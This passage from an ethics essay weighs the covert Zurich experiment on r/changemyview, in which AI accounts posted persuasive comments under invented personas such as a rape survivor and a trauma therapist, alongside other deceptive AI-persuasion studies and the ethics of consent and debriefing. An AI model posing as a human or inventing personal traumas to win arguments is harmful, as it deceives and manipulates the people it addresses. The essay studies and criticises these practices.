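The researchers defended themselves in consequentialist terms. They said the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to manipulate them. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to sway public opinion.

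Consequentialists can disagree about how much the Reddit experiment could have added to studies that don't need secret accounts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) drew on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. This finding seems to make the Reddit experiment unnecessary. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that such results don't carry over to the real world, which would make field experiments more valuable.

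*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) supports both sides. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36. The Zurich researchers were therefore right that artificial settings can mislead, but Kalla showed this without intruding on an online forum.

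Kalla's experiment didn't answer the Zurich researchers' question, though. His participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them, whereas the Reddit users knew that strangers were trying to persuade them but not that some were machines. A consequentialist who worries about machines posing as people will think the Zurich experiment could have taught us something new. Another will point out that people come to this forum hoping to hear good arguments and give up nothing by awarding a delta, so we can learn little about elections from the results.

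Unlike a nurse who secretly drugs a patient, researchers who want to publish can't keep an experiment secret for long. The Zurich team planned to disclose its experiment all along, so the only uncertainty was how people would react. Suppose, with invented figures, that the secret experiment was worth 100 units if published and nothing if not, and that an open one would have been worth 60. Even if the secrecy harmed nobody, the secret version was better only if the chance of an outcry that stopped publication was below 40 percent. A consequentialist who judges by expected value can't condemn the researchers just because things went badly. But the researchers knew they were breaking the forum's rules and had read the committee's warning, so they had little reason to expect a calm response.

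The damage to later research is also hard to estimate. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who ask first, and they feared that publication would encourage others not to ask. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell research lab on online communities, doubted that the forum could serve its purpose if members suspected one another of being bots. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, had joined the forum because it seemed a "safe human place" and said he felt violated.

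A more relaxed consequentialist will note that the AI posted at most 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments. If other people's bots already post there, members may even be better off trusting strangers a little less. But they can't tell which strangers to distrust, so honest people will lose some of that trust too.

### Moderators, personas and the verdicts

Asking each user for consent would have ruined the experiment, but the researchers could still have asked the moderators. The moderators say they would have refused. If the researchers expected a refusal, they had a reason to stop. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed by Horizons, compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers approach before they study the pupils.

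The moderators could have let the researchers in, but they couldn't have consented on behalf of 3.8 million members. A rights theorist would still object to the personas, because someone who answers a "fellow survivor" with her own story of rape hasn't agreed to tell it to a computer program. Hurst thinks the trauma therapist persona alone would probably have taken the experiment out of the low-risk category, though she admits she might not have foreseen it if she had reviewed the plan.

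Virtue ethicists can accept some disguises, but an honest person could have tested whether AI argues well without inventing a rape. The researchers also asked the moderators not to name them, and Swissinfo reports that they feared reprisals. That fear was reasonable, and it should have helped them see why a stranger might not want a program to profile her.

| Study | Consequentialist sum | Rights-based test | Virtue test |
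|---|---|---|---|
| Students' profiles (2008) | Release wrong: a safer way of sharing would have kept most of the benefit | Fails: one email could have reached the whole class | Careless: the codebook gave the college away |
| News feeds (2014) | Uncertain: it depends on whether Facebook was likely to improve the feed | Fails: Facebook could have asked for volunteers | Mixed: the team published openly but never told the subjects |
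| AI comments (2025) | Probably wrong: the researchers could have foreseen an outcry that stopped publication | Fails: they could have asked the moderators | Fails: they invented a rape victim to win arguments |

The rights-based verdicts are the most uniform because in each case the researchers could have asked somebody for permission. The consequentialist verdicts could change more easily. If Facebook had used its results to make a billion people's feeds slightly better, or if the Reddit findings had helped to expose an election campaign run by bots, a consequentialist might have to approve.

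### Objecting to a test but not to what it compares

Some people who dislike online experiments may dislike experiments in general. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one of their scenarios, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps. Some participants read that he prints the list on every doctor's badge, and others read that he displays it on a poster in every procedure room. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to one method or the other, compares the results after a year, and adopts the better method for everyone. Participants rated how appropriate his decision was.

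In 16 studies covering nine topics, from health care to self-driving cars, the 5,873 participants often rated the comparison as less appropriate than either policy on its own. The effect was just as strong among people with more education and scientific knowledge. Some participants thought that the director needed consent to try a policy on half the patients but not to impose it on all of them, and some thought that experts should already know which method works. Neither belief fully explained the effect.

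Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) objected in *The minimum mean paradox* that averages can create this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half of people rate the badges 5 and the poster 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 4. If everyone rates the experiment the same as the policy they like less, it averages 3, although nobody rates it below both policies.

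To test this explanation, researchers need each person's rating of all three options. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports these ratings from 1,955 people in five further studies. Many people rated the experiment below *both* policies. But Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) concluded that this "experiment aversion" isn't a general dislike of experiments. It seems real in some scenarios, and nobody knows how common it is outside them. These studies asked people to rate stories and didn't measure how patients feel when they learn that they were in such a trial.

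Suppose the hospital would have 100 deaths a year with one method and 90 with the other, and the director has no idea which is better. If he picks one, the expected number of deaths is 95 a year. If he gives each method to half the patients for a year, the expected number that year is also 95, but he then knows which method is better and can use it to bring deaths down to 90. The trial exposes patients to no more risk than guessing would, and afterwards it saves five lives a year on average compared with guessing.

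A consequentialist should count any distress the trial causes, even if it comes from a mistaken belief. She shouldn't also count the objection itself as a harm, unless she is a desire theorist who thinks the trial thwarts a wish the patients have about their own lives. Here, the distress would have to be very great to outweigh five lives a year. If people object because they think the director already knows the answer, he could reduce their distress by telling them he doesn't.

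A rights theorist could defend the objectors by saying that the sum leaves out a wrong, since the trial uses patients to produce knowledge while an ordinary policy only treats them. But the director isn't giving any patient a method he thinks is worse, and it's hard to see why a patient has a claim to be asked about a badge only if other patients get a poster. The objection looks like a mistake unless someone can identify something the trial does to patients that neither policy does.

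This doesn't help the Zurich researchers. People who object to their experiment accept neither of the things it compared, since the forum banned undisclosed AI with or without personalized arguments. Facebook's experiment is closer to the hospital's, because the company was already filtering everyone's feed. But many users apparently didn't know about the filtering, so their silence was weak evidence that they accepted it.

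### Can people agree to be deceived?

The Zurich researchers' best argument was that disclosure would have ruined the experiment. Psychologists have long made the same argument. Clarke's *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* cites a survey of more than 1,000 articles published in social psychology journals between 1959 and 1979, which found that 58 percent of the studies involved deception. In the most notorious, Stanley Milgram led people to believe that they were giving another person painful electric shocks.

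Clarke found no case in which social scientists had formally added up the benefits and harms of deceiving people. They tended to emphasize the value of their research and play down the harm. One defender of deception wrote that the main danger to the typical subject was boredom. Clarke also finds it odd that the benefits go mostly to researchers and to science, while the subjects bear nearly all the harm. A utilitarian doesn't object to that in itself.

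The usual remedy is debriefing, or telling people afterwards what really happened. It can do some good. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants in advance that some information might not be accurate. Before participants left, the researchers also gave a structured correction to everyone to whom the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory. In other cases debriefing does little. Many of Milgram's subjects learned that they would hurt a stranger because someone in authority told them to, and no explanation could undo that. Clarke adds that people who learn a researcher has lied to them may not believe the debriefing either.

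A consequentialist will therefore debrief people when it is likely to help. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers told an AI assistant to argue that experts were exaggerating a flood risk. They decided not to debrief participants because they judged the danger low, given that the city and its flood barrier were fictional. That is a reasonable estimate of the harm to participants' beliefs, but an explanation would have taken only a minute, and participants might have liked to know that the assistant had a hidden purpose.

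Hurst wants researchers to go further and let people withdraw their data after a debriefing. This limits how the data can be used afterward, but it can also distort the results. If the people whom the AI persuaded most easily are embarrassed and withdraw, the AI will look less persuasive than it was. A rights theorist would object that permission comes too late. Clarke argues that if someone wouldn't have joined had she known the truth, researchers have already violated her autonomy, whatever happens to her data.

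He makes one near exception for research that only observes people, because the main way it can wrong them is by using the information without permission. The Harvard study fits this well, since the team could have come close to proper consent by asking the students in 2008, before releasing anything. Facebook and the Zurich researchers had already acted on their subjects, so asking later could not have done as much.

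A virtue ethicist will look at what the deceiver had reason to expect. Someone who plans a surprise party misleads her friend for weeks, but nobody calls her dishonest, because she has good reason to think he'll be pleased. The Zurich researchers had read a rule against what they were doing, so they had reason to expect objections, and planning to explain themselves later didn't make them honest in the meantime.

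Clarke's own proposal is *indirect consent*. Suppose my Aunt Mabel knows me well and cares about me. The researcher tells her everything about the study, including the deception, and she tells me only whether she thinks I should take part. If I join on her advice, I have made my own rational decision, much as I do when I eat packaged food because I trust the regulator that checked it. Few people have such an adviser available, so Clarke suggests that independent institutions could give this advice instead. For example, an ethics committee might announce that a study suits most people but not those easily shaken by unwelcome discoveries about themselves.

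This comes closer than debriefing to satisfying all three approaches. The subject waives her claim to be told everything, and nobody lies to her about whether something is hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI, used part of this approach. Its consent form stated that the researchers would not describe every detail in advance, and participants received a full explanation at the end. However, the form did not provide for an adviser who knew the secret and was on the participant's side.

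A consequentialist will favor indirect consent if the advice is good and the results remain valid. People who know that something is hidden may become suspicious, which the Zurich researchers wanted to avoid. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people to join a year-long panel in which a minority of the studies will hide something. By the eighth month, few members will still be suspicious.

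Clarke thinks indirect consent can't realistically work outside the laboratory, and that researchers should give up deceptive field studies that they can't reproduce in the lab. He was writing in 1999 about experiments like fake heart attacks in the street, where nobody can ask the passersby beforehand. But the moderators of an online forum could ask members whether they would accept a few undisclosed experiments a year, examine each proposal in confidence, and let anyone who objects keep their posts out of the experiments. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes a weaker compromise in an earlier Reddit study. The researchers identified their accounts as research bots in the profiles but not in each comment, and accepted that some people would miss it.

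Many members of a large forum would never see the moderators' question either, so a strict rights theorist would include only members who had agreed. The members of r/changemyview might well have said no. The researchers would then have had to find another forum, or start one and persuade people to join.
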